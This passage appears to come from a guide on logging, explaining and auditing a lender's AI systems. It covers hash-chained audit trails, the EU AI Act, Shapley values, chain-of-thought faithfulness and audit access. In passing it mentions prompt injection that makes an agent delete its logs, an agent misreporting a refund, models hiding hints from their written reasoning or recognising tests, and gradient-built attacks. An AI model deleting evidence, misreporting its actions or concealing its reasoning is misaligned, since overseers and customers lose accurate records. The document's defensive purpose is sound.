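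Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, build the outside copy into their design, FG-Trac. It combines the records' hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. FG-Trac places this last hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite, and keeps the records private. The lender's six components write 120,000 records in a day. Proving that one of them belongs to the log takes only 17 hashes, because 17 rounds of pairing can cover up to 2¹⁷, or 131,072, records, and the auditor does not need to see anyone else's application.

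FG-Trac tracks how a developer used each training example, but does not log live decisions. It records when the example entered the data, whether it was used for training or testing, and how it influenced the model. It estimates this influence by comparing the directions in which two examples push the model's parameters at several saved points in training. At the lender, it could show whether a past borrower's file was used to train version 4.2. The influence estimate requires a model trained with gradients, such as a neural network, so it would not work if the lender's scoring model consisted of ordinary decision trees.

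Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on 60,000 small photographs and on brain scans from two groups of 871 and 582 people. Accuracy barely changed. Each pass through the training data took less than 2% longer with the photographs, but 2.5 to 2.9 times as long with the brain scans. The log for the photographs reached about 1.2 GB after 100 passes. The recomputed hashes matched those on the blockchain in every run, which shows that the software works when nobody interferes with it but is weaker evidence about what would happen under an attack.

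### What an intact chain leaves unproven

A valid chain with a hash stored outside the company proves that nobody has changed the records since that hash left, but not that the log was complete or true when the software wrote it. The chain will protect the false income of 240 euros in the 12 March entry as well as it would a correct figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop an operator from bypassing or suppressing logging before the hash reaches the blockchain.

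Counting entries helps check whether a log is complete. If the connecting software counts 20,000 calls to the scoring model in a day and the log contains 19,950 entries for them, 50 are missing. Checking whether the entries are true requires comparing them with something outside the log, such as the payslip or the bank's statement of a refund.

Both problems are worse if a component writes its own log. If the customer-service agent can write to the folder that holds its records, a defect might make it overwrite them, or an attacker might hide an instruction in a customer's message that makes it delete the evidence. The agent may also report a refund of 30 euros when it refunded 300. The harness should therefore write the log entry, using the request it sends to the payment system and the reply it receives. The log should be on a separate system with separate passwords, and accept new entries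 but no edits. Neither the agent nor the engineers who maintain it should be able to change that setting.

### Why a language model may not repeat its answer

Staff who rerun the scoring model with the March inputs will almost certainly get 31% again, but they may get a different answer if they rerun a language model.

One cause of varying output is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. Developers can avoid the random draw by always taking the most probable token, or they can record the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws.

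Answers may still differ because computers round numbers, which means the order in which numbers are added can change the result. A computer with about 16 digits of precision calculates (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 as 1, but (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ as 0. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. All later text depends on that token, so the two answers may diverge from there.

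In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, a US AI company, published a way to make a language model give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. They first gave a large open model one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the number of requests being processed together, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since added similar modes.

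These modes help the lender only if it runs the model itself or its supplier offers them. Even then, a change of hardware or software can alter the result, and a supplier may update or withdraw the model. The lender should therefore treat the stored output as the evidence of what happened in March and use reruns to learn how the model tends to behave. If the document reader returns 240 in 18 of 20 attempts at the same payslip, the error is systematic, but if it does so only once, the error may be due to chance.

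When staff rerun an agent, they must not repeat its actions, or the customer would receive a second refund. They can instead give the agent the tool results from the log. This works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it makes a different call, the log has no result to return and the comparison can't continue.

### Storage and the duty to delete

Storage is cheap. If each of the six components writes a 10 kB record for each application, the lender stores 20,000 × 6 × 10 kB, or 1.2 GB, a day and about 220 GB in six months. At an assumed price of 0.02 euros per gigabyte a month, that costs less than 5 euros a month. The documents take more space. With two 1 MB images per application, they add 40 GB a day and 7.3 TB in six months, which costs about 146 euros a month. An agent's log can also be much larger than 10 kB per case, because it includes every prompt and tool result.

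Privacy is a stronger reason to limit the log, which contains incomes, debts and payslips. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose, and in some cases gives people a right to have their data erased. That right has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that participants at a workshop on AI incidents by the US standards institute NIST saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to examine how logging guidance should change but has set no deadline.

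Deleting a record also breaks the hash chain, just as tampering does. The lender can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate store and putting only a hash of that data in the chain. If the lender deletes the data, the hash remains, so the chain stays valid.

A plain hash is not enough for this, because an outsider can guess the data behind it. A computer can hash all of the about 10,000 plausible whole-euro monthly incomes in under a second and find the match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing and delete that number together with the data. FG-Trac's published formula for disguising people's identities adds no such number, so anyone with a list of possible user names could test them one by one.

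The lender has to judge how long to keep the data. If it deleted everything after six months, the evidence for the 12 March refusal would be gone on 12 September, eight days before the complaint. When the lender approves a loan, it has reason to keep the record at least until the customer has repaid it, which takes three years in the earlier example. It has less reason to keep a refused applicant's data that long. A reasonable compromise is to allow a realistic period for complaints, then delete her images and keep the versions, values and approvals for longer.

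### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. The lender is both the provider and the deployer of its credit-scoring model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be designed to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. A lender has to work out for itself which fields serve the law's purposes.

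Article 19, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, to set a different period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

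The phrase "under their control" limits these duties when a supplier runs the component. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the lender needs a contract that gives it copies and gives its auditors access.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. Its preamble blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page gives the new dates:

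| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring as an Annex III use, so the lender's deadline is 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, systems already in use by then may get a grace period, whose scope the amendment also clarifies. The customer-service agent can lose money faster than the scoring model, but it is probably not high-risk if it only answers questions and refunds fees.

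The lender has a practical reason to start logging earlier. If it approves a three-year loan in October 2026 and the customer disputes the decision in 2028, logs that begin in December 2027 will not include that decision.

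## Explaining a single decision

Staff can learn from the audit trail which inputs and which model version led to a refusal, but not why that version estimated a high risk from those inputs. Suppose the lender refuses a man who takes home 1,700 euros a month and pays 700 euros towards existing debts. The scoring model estimates his probability of default at 30%, and the lender's limit is 5%. The lender could explain this refusal in three ways.

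| Route | What the lender could tell him |
|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | You have 7 risk points, 3 for income and 4 for debt. We refuse at 6. |
| An explanation computed afterwards | Your income raised the estimated risk by 8 percentage points and your debts raised it by 12. |
| A counterfactual | If you had paid 300 euros a month on your debts instead of 700, we would have approved the loan. |

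The lender would have to replace its current model to use a readable one. The other two routes work with the existing model, which has 300 inputs. The example simplifies these to income and debt.

### A scorecard that an applicant can add up

For example, a lender's scorecard might add 3 risk points for a net income below 2,000 euros, 4 for debt payments above 40% of income, 3 for a missed payment in the past year, and 2 for less than a year in the current job. An applicant with 7 points is refused a loan. Four of those points come from his debt payments, which take up 41% of his income. He can check the sum and dispute any wrong answer. He can also see that paying 20 euros less a month would remove all 4 debt points and get him the loan, which is a weakness of the scorecard.

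Readable models can be much more detailed than this. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes one built from about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 inputs each. The data came from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. The model groups related inputs, scores each group and combines the scores.

One input is an outside rating of the applicant, where a higher rating means lower risk. An applicant rated 33 gets 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. The model then subtracts 1.094 because the rating is not missing, leaving 1.799. An applicant rated 73 is below only 76 and 81, and ends with 0.269. Since none of the four additions can be negative, a worse rating can never reduce the estimated risk.

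### Shapley values

If the lender keeps its complex model, it can compute an explanation afterwards. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here, the method divides the difference between the man's estimated risk and the average risk among the model's inputs.

The estimate is 0.10 with neither input known, 0.16 with only his income, 0.20 with only his debt and 0.30 with both. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the estimate.

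| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
| Debt first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The two contributions add up to 0.20, which is exactly the gap between 0.10 and 0.30. For n inputs, the contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the estimate when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 300 inputs there are 2³⁰⁰ such estimates, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so software uses a sample of them or shortcuts that work for certain types of model.

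Most models can't run with an input missing. The software usually fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results, so the starting figure of 0.10 depends on who those applicants are. If the lender compared the man only with approved customers, whose average risk might be 0.02, his contributions would add up to 0.28.

Shapley values describe the model but don't show what causes defaults. For example, people with irregular work may both borrow more and miss more payments. Paying off a loan would then lower the model's estimate of their risk but do little to reduce the actual risk.

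They are also a poor guide to what the man should do. Subtracting debt's 0.12 from 0.30 leaves 0.18, which is still far above the limit, yet the model would approve him if his debt payments were 300 euros. The 0.12 measures the effect of including his actual debt rather than leaving it out, but he needs to know the effect of a smaller debt. The averaging also hides how income and debt combine. Income alone adds 0.06 and debt alone adds 0.10. Including both adds a further 0.04, which the method splits equally between them.

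Explanations of this kind can seem to contradict each other. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe credit-score messages that list a customer's low credit use as a positive and having too few accounts as a negative, so the customer can't tell whether to borrow more or less.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR without examining the model's internal workings. Suppose a model f rejected a man's application x because f(x) was above the limit of 0.05. The software changes the inputs and reruns the model to find the application x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) within the limit.

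Suppose the lender finds two altered versions of the man's application that pass. In one, his debt payments are 400 euros lower, and in the other, his income is 1,200 euros higher. The change in debt payments is smaller in euros. But if debt payments typically vary by 300 euros between applicants and incomes by 1,000, the change in debt payments is 1.33 times the usual variation, while the change in income is only 1.2 times. Which change is smallest therefore depends on how the lender chooses to measure it, so it is safer to give him both options. The lender should also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

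A counterfactual is true only of the model that made the decision. The lender retrains its model every month, so it may still refuse a man who spends a year reducing his debts. The letter should say that the lender "would have approved" the loan if his debts had been lower, because this wording doesn't commit the lender to approving a later application.

The method does help applicants notice when an input is wrong. In the March refusal, the document reader had misread an income of 2,400 euros as 240. The woman might have believed a letter that said only that her income was too low, but she would have seen the error at once if the letter had said that the lender used an income of 240 euros and would have approved her at 900. Printing the values that the model used takes almost no effort, and it lets applicants catch some of the 400 daily misreadings that staff have missed.

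### Readable models or tested performance

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and courts should not rely on explanations of complex models at all. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. The lender refuses 12,000 applications a day, so at that rate it could give 1,200 people a day a wrong reason. Even an explanation that predicts the model's results well can be wrong about which inputs the model uses.

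Her other main claim is that complex models often have no advantage to set against this. When data consist of meaningful fields such as income and age, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple methods. Her best-known example is COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. An algorithm found that list by minimising:

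error rate + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Fewer inputs also mean fewer chances for a mistake. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS surveys contain an error. With 130 answers, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. At the same rate, 95% of applications with 300 inputs would contain at least one error, compared with 10% of applications with ten inputs.

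The main reply is that people should judge a model by how well it performs in tests. Alex John London argued this for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because it helped patients. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate model because nobody can interpret it harms patients.

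The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Rudin does not ask anyone to accept a worse model. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, or at least that companies should have to report the readable model's accuracy. Whether readable models are less accurate can be measured, and for credit the evidence is mixed. Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest that a carefully designed readable model may lose no accuracy, but other researchers have found neural networks more accurate on the same FICO data.

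A small gap in accuracy can be expensive. If the complex model decided 1% more of the lender's applications correctly, it would get 200 more right each day. The document reader's fault caused 144 wrong decisions a day, which cost 60,000 euros, or about 417 euros each. At that rate, the extra accuracy would be worth around 83,000 euros a day.

The lender can't rely on tests alone either, because repayment results come late and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Aspirin, London's example, had trials that compared patients who took it with patients who did not. A readable model does not supply the missing outcomes, but a credit officer can notice an absurd rule in it before any loan defaults. Nobody has a readable model that reads photographs of payslips as well as a neural network does, but tests are enough for the document reader because clerks can check its answers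 against the payslips.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether people who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. The models behaved identically otherwise.

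People who could see the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow that output more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that information overload was the cause, and that participants were too busy with the formula to notice that the apartment was unusual.

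*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explaining an AI system's individual answers made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with a system about as accurate as they were.

Explanations work better when they are easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people across five studies to solve mazes with a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer quick to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations did not help when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze.

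None of these participants was a credit officer, and mistakes had little consequence for them. Still, the maze result suggests that an officer's screen should show evidence that is quick to check. A list of 300 Shapley values takes longer to check than the application itself. If the screen shows the payslip image next to the income the model used, the officer can compare them in five seconds, which would expose the misread 240 euros.

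### Written reasoning by language models

Many language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and it can make the customer-service agent seem to explain its decisions. When the agent refunds a fee, its log may contain the sentence "The customer was charged twice, so a refund is due." An investigator would want to know whether the double charge really led to the refund.

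Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two ways reasoning can be unfaithful: including something that does not reflect the real process, and leaving out something that mattered. Faithful reasoning can still be incorrect. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging single pieces of reasoning, counts a flawed argument as faithful if the model actually followed it.

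In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model then switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 mentioned the influence of one kind of hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

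Reasoning models did better than their predecessors but still failed to mention the hint in a large share of cases. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys this research, notes an earlier finding that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Companies have since replaced the 2025 models, and the same percentages may not hold for their successors.

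METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, is more hopeful in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. But when METR used hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. An investigator can therefore trust the written reasoning more for a difficult task than for a simple choice, such as whether to refund 30 euros. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), however, warns that overseeing a model by reading its reasoning is unreliable because some influences may never appear there.

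Staff can also test a particular explanation. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The lender could give its agent the logged conversation 20 times with two charges on the account and 20 times with one. If the agent proposes a refund in 19 of the first 20 runs and 2 of the second 20, the double charge drove the decision. If it proposes a refund in 17 of the runs with a single charge, something else did, perhaps the customer's angry tone. The test requires only the logged inputs and a harness that blocks real payments, not access to the model's inner workings.

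It matters which text the lender keeps, because a reasoning model's thinking and its final answer can diverge. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this problem in models whose weights are public. *Lie to Me* reports one research group's finding that the internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the thinking, and the lender should find out whether its supplier does this before signing a contract.

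### What interpretability research can show

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model instead of the text it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was already deployed. They identified internal patterns that correspond to concepts and drew graphs of how these patterns influenced one another and the answer. In one case, the model's account of how it added two numbers did not match the calculation in the graph.

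The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a person needed hours to interpret the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the graph covered only part of the calculation. A conversation between the lender's agent and a customer is hundreds or thousands of words long. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the lender does not have if it rents the model from a supplier.

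Developers can study a model's general tendencies by examining its internals. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal patterns linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often. This finding helps developers judge how far to trust test results, but it would not explain why an agent denied a particular customer a refund. To explain that decision, the lender has to rely on the log and on reruns with changed inputs.

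### Legal duties to explain

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to specific reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant missed its minimum score. The reasons must be the main ones, so a ranking of Shapley values could help select them if it describes the model accurately. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when a decision relies on a credit report. This requirement applies to anyone who uses such a report, including landlords and employers, as a circular in the Federal Register (2024) notes.

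*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), stated that creditors using complex algorithms must give specific reasons even if those algorithms prevent them from identifying the reasons accurately. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular and a later one about the same notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation but did not change the act or the regulation, so a US lender that can't say why its model refused someone still risks breaking the law.

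In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how companies must explain automated decisions under the GDPR. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found them not creditworthy enough. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

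The words "actually applied" help to settle whether the law requires explanations to be accurate, a question Rudin raised in 2018. An explanation from a stand-in model whose outputs differ from the real model's would be hard to defend under this ruling. Companies also can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

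A sound letter to the man with 700 euros of debt payments would list the data the lender used, with their values, and state that a model estimated his risk at 30% against a limit of 5%. It would add that debt and income mattered most, and that payments of 300 euros would have led to approval.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need only be based on the system's output, so the right could help an applicant whose case a credit officer decided after seeing the score, which the GDPR right may not cover.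 Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In the version of the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. But the postponement to December 2027 also covers the rules that define a high-risk system, and Article 86 depends on that definition. The amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union also exempts most systems in service by then, until their design changes significantly. It does not specify whether retraining a scoring model every month counts as such a change. In the meantime, the lender's refused applicants can rely on the GDPR.

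## Having the system audited

When the lender explains a refusal, the applicant has to take its word for it, and even an honest explanation of one refusal does not show how often the system is wrong. An audit addresses both problems. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of collecting and evaluating evidence about an organisation's actions or properties, and reporting the results to the people they concern.

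An audit of the lender's document reader might go like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Question and standard | The auditor and the lender agree on what to check: does the reader misread the income on more than 1% of applications? |
| Scope | They choose version 3.1 of the reader and all applications from July to September |
| Access | The lender opens the audit trail and the payslip images, and lets the auditor interview engineers and complaints staff |
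| Sampling | The auditor draws 600 applications at random and adds some with unusual payslips |
| Tests | A clerk who has not seen the reader's output types in each income, and the auditor compares the two figures |
| Findings | In the random sample, 18 of the 600 differ, or 3%, so the reader fails |
| Repair | The lender restores the previous version and corrects the past decisions |
| Repeat | The auditor tests the restored version on new applications |

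### Choosing the standard and the scope

An auditor can't collect evidence on whether a scoring model is fair until somebody defines "fair". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, derives audit criteria from a New York City law on hiring software. At a minimum, the law requires a comparison of how the software treats different groups of applicants. The paper's criteria also cover the employer's governance and a risk assessment, on the grounds that mathematical measures alone miss some of the effects of bias. An employer could therefore meet the law's minimum requirement but fail an audit that uses the paper's criteria.

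Foalem and colleagues describe three common approaches to auditing information systems. A risk-based audit starts with the areas of highest risk, which at the lender might be the agent that pays refunds. A compliance audit checks a system against laws and standards, such as the duty to give refused applicants specific reasons. A process audit examines how people work, for example whether anyone really reviews a new scoring model before approving it.

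The auditor also has to decide how far up the supply chain to look. Mökander and colleagues propose auditing large language models in three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. A model audit examines the model after initial training but before release, and an application audit examines a product built with it. For the lender's customer-service agent, only the application audit concerns the lender's own work. The other two concern its supplier, and the lender usually has to rely on whatever results the supplier provides.

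A model audit can't show whether the agent refunds the right fees, because that depends on the lender's prompt, tools and fee table. But Mökander and colleagues intend the results from one layer to inform the audits of the others. If the model audit finds that the model tends to obey instructions hidden in documents, the application auditor should send the agent test messages that contain hidden instructions.

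### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different levels of access. The document reader can illustrate the main levels.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this could establish about the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Send inputs and see outputs | It reads a particular payslip as 240 euros |
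| Internals ("white box") | Inspect the model's parameters and intermediate calculations, and retrain it | Certain features of the payslip contribute to the misreading |
| Documents and staff ("outside the box") | Read code, training data and earlier test results, and question the developers | The training data contained almost no payslips of this kind |

An auditor can use queries to prove that a failure exists, but not to rule out others, because nobody can try every input. Queries also test the system only as a whole, so an auditor who can only submit loan applications to the lender's platform can't tell whether the document reader or the scoring model caused a wrong approval or refusal. At Knight Capital, an auditor who sent ordinary orders to the router in early July 2012 would probably have found nothing wrong, because the old Power Peg function ran only on orders with a particular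 setting. Reading the source code could have revealed the function.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for failures systematically. The main tool is the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The auditor uses it to find changes that push the model towards an error. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers computed the attacks on openly available models and then found that they also worked on these two closed models.

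Access to a model's internals can also give an auditor evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose she wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics. If she can only query the model, the most she can do is collect conversations in which it doesn't. If she can see the internals, she can train a simple classifier to predict whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal from the model's intermediate calculations. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of test conversations, though a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

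Documents and interviews help the auditor choose her tests. If the lender's engineers have already tested the reader on blurred images, she can test something else. If they trained it mostly on payslips from large employers, she knows to try payslips from small ones.

A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that any informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system, work for any type of model, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor may also be querying a different version from the one customers use. At the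 lender, she could check this by rerunning some logged applications and comparing the results with the audit trail.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since the later one leaves open which audits need more than queries. The access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out. For misread incomes, the payslips and the reader's outputs are enough. Finding out whether the scoring model uses an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity is much harder. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, so the auditor would also need the training data and the model's internals.

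### Secrecy and security

Developers object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets, or leak a powerful model to people who would misuse it. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They describe three types of safeguard against such leaks that other industries already use or researchers have proposed.

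One technical safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's servers, where the auditor sends her analyses and receives only the results. In one version, she writes her tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits the tests to run on the real ones. Some results, however, reveal enough about the parameters for someone to reconstruct them, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

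The auditor can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites in person.

The third safeguard against leaks is legal. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, agree specific terms with each client and must avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules for AI auditors could reduce the risk of leaks to the level a company already accepts from its employees. Employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

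These safeguards make it harder for developers to refuse access, but they can weaken the audit. If every test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see what the auditor is looking for. The contract should therefore prohibit changes to the system during the audit, and the auditor should hold some tests back until the end.

### How many cases to check

Suppose the auditor draws 300 applications at random, compares each with its payslip and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, an auditor who finds no errors in n cases can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

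The same formula gives the sample that she needs to catch a known type of fault. The chance of drawing at least one affected case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The lender's fault affects 2% of applications, so a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected application (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). The total number of applications hardly matters, and the same sample size works about as well for two million as for 20,000.

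However, catching one error does not prove a new fault. If the reader normally misreads 1% of applications, a sample of 149 will contain at least one error 78% of the time even when nothing has changed. The auditor in the first table therefore draws 600. She would expect about 6 errors in normal operation and 18 with the fault, and chance alone rarely produces a difference that large.

A brief fault is also harder to detect. If the fault ran for only 21 of the 90 days under review, it affected about 0.5% of the quarter's applications, and the chance that 149 cases include at least one of them falls to about 50%.

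Random samples are poor at finding faults confined to a small group. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 daily applications include a foreign payslip, and the reader misreads 40 of these. That is 40% of the group but only 0.2% of all applications. A random sample of 300 applications would include one or two with foreign payslips on average, and would have a 55% chance of containing none of the errors. In that case, the auditor could truthfully report an error rate below 1%. If she instead drew six applications at random from this group, she would have a 95% chance of finding an error (1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95).

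To do that, the auditor has to know that the group exists. A complaints officer may have noticed that applicants with foreign payslips complain more often, which is another reason to interview staff. The auditor should also draw the sample herself from the full list of applications in the audit trail, because a lender that chooses the cases can leave out the embarrassing ones.

### After the findings

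A useful audit report states which version of the system and what period the auditor examined, how she chose the cases and what access she had. Casper and colleagues conclude that properly interpreting an audit's results requires knowing the auditor's access and methods. For example, a finding of no discrimination is weak evidence if the auditor could only send queries for an afternoon.

The auditor should test a repair on new cases. If engineers retrain the reader on the 18 payslips it misread, it may read those 18 correctly and still fail on others like them. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that queries produce examples of a failure but reveal little about its cause, so developers tend to train on the examples and may not fix the cause.

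How often to repeat the audit depends on how often the system changes. The lender retrains its scoring model every month, so an annual audit of the current version would examine one version in twelve. Foalem and colleagues describe continuous auditing, in which software checks transactions and logs all year round instead of at fixed intervals. The lender could run automatic checks on every new version and have an outside auditor examine the system once a year, including whether the automatic checks work.

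### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must examine each tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary.

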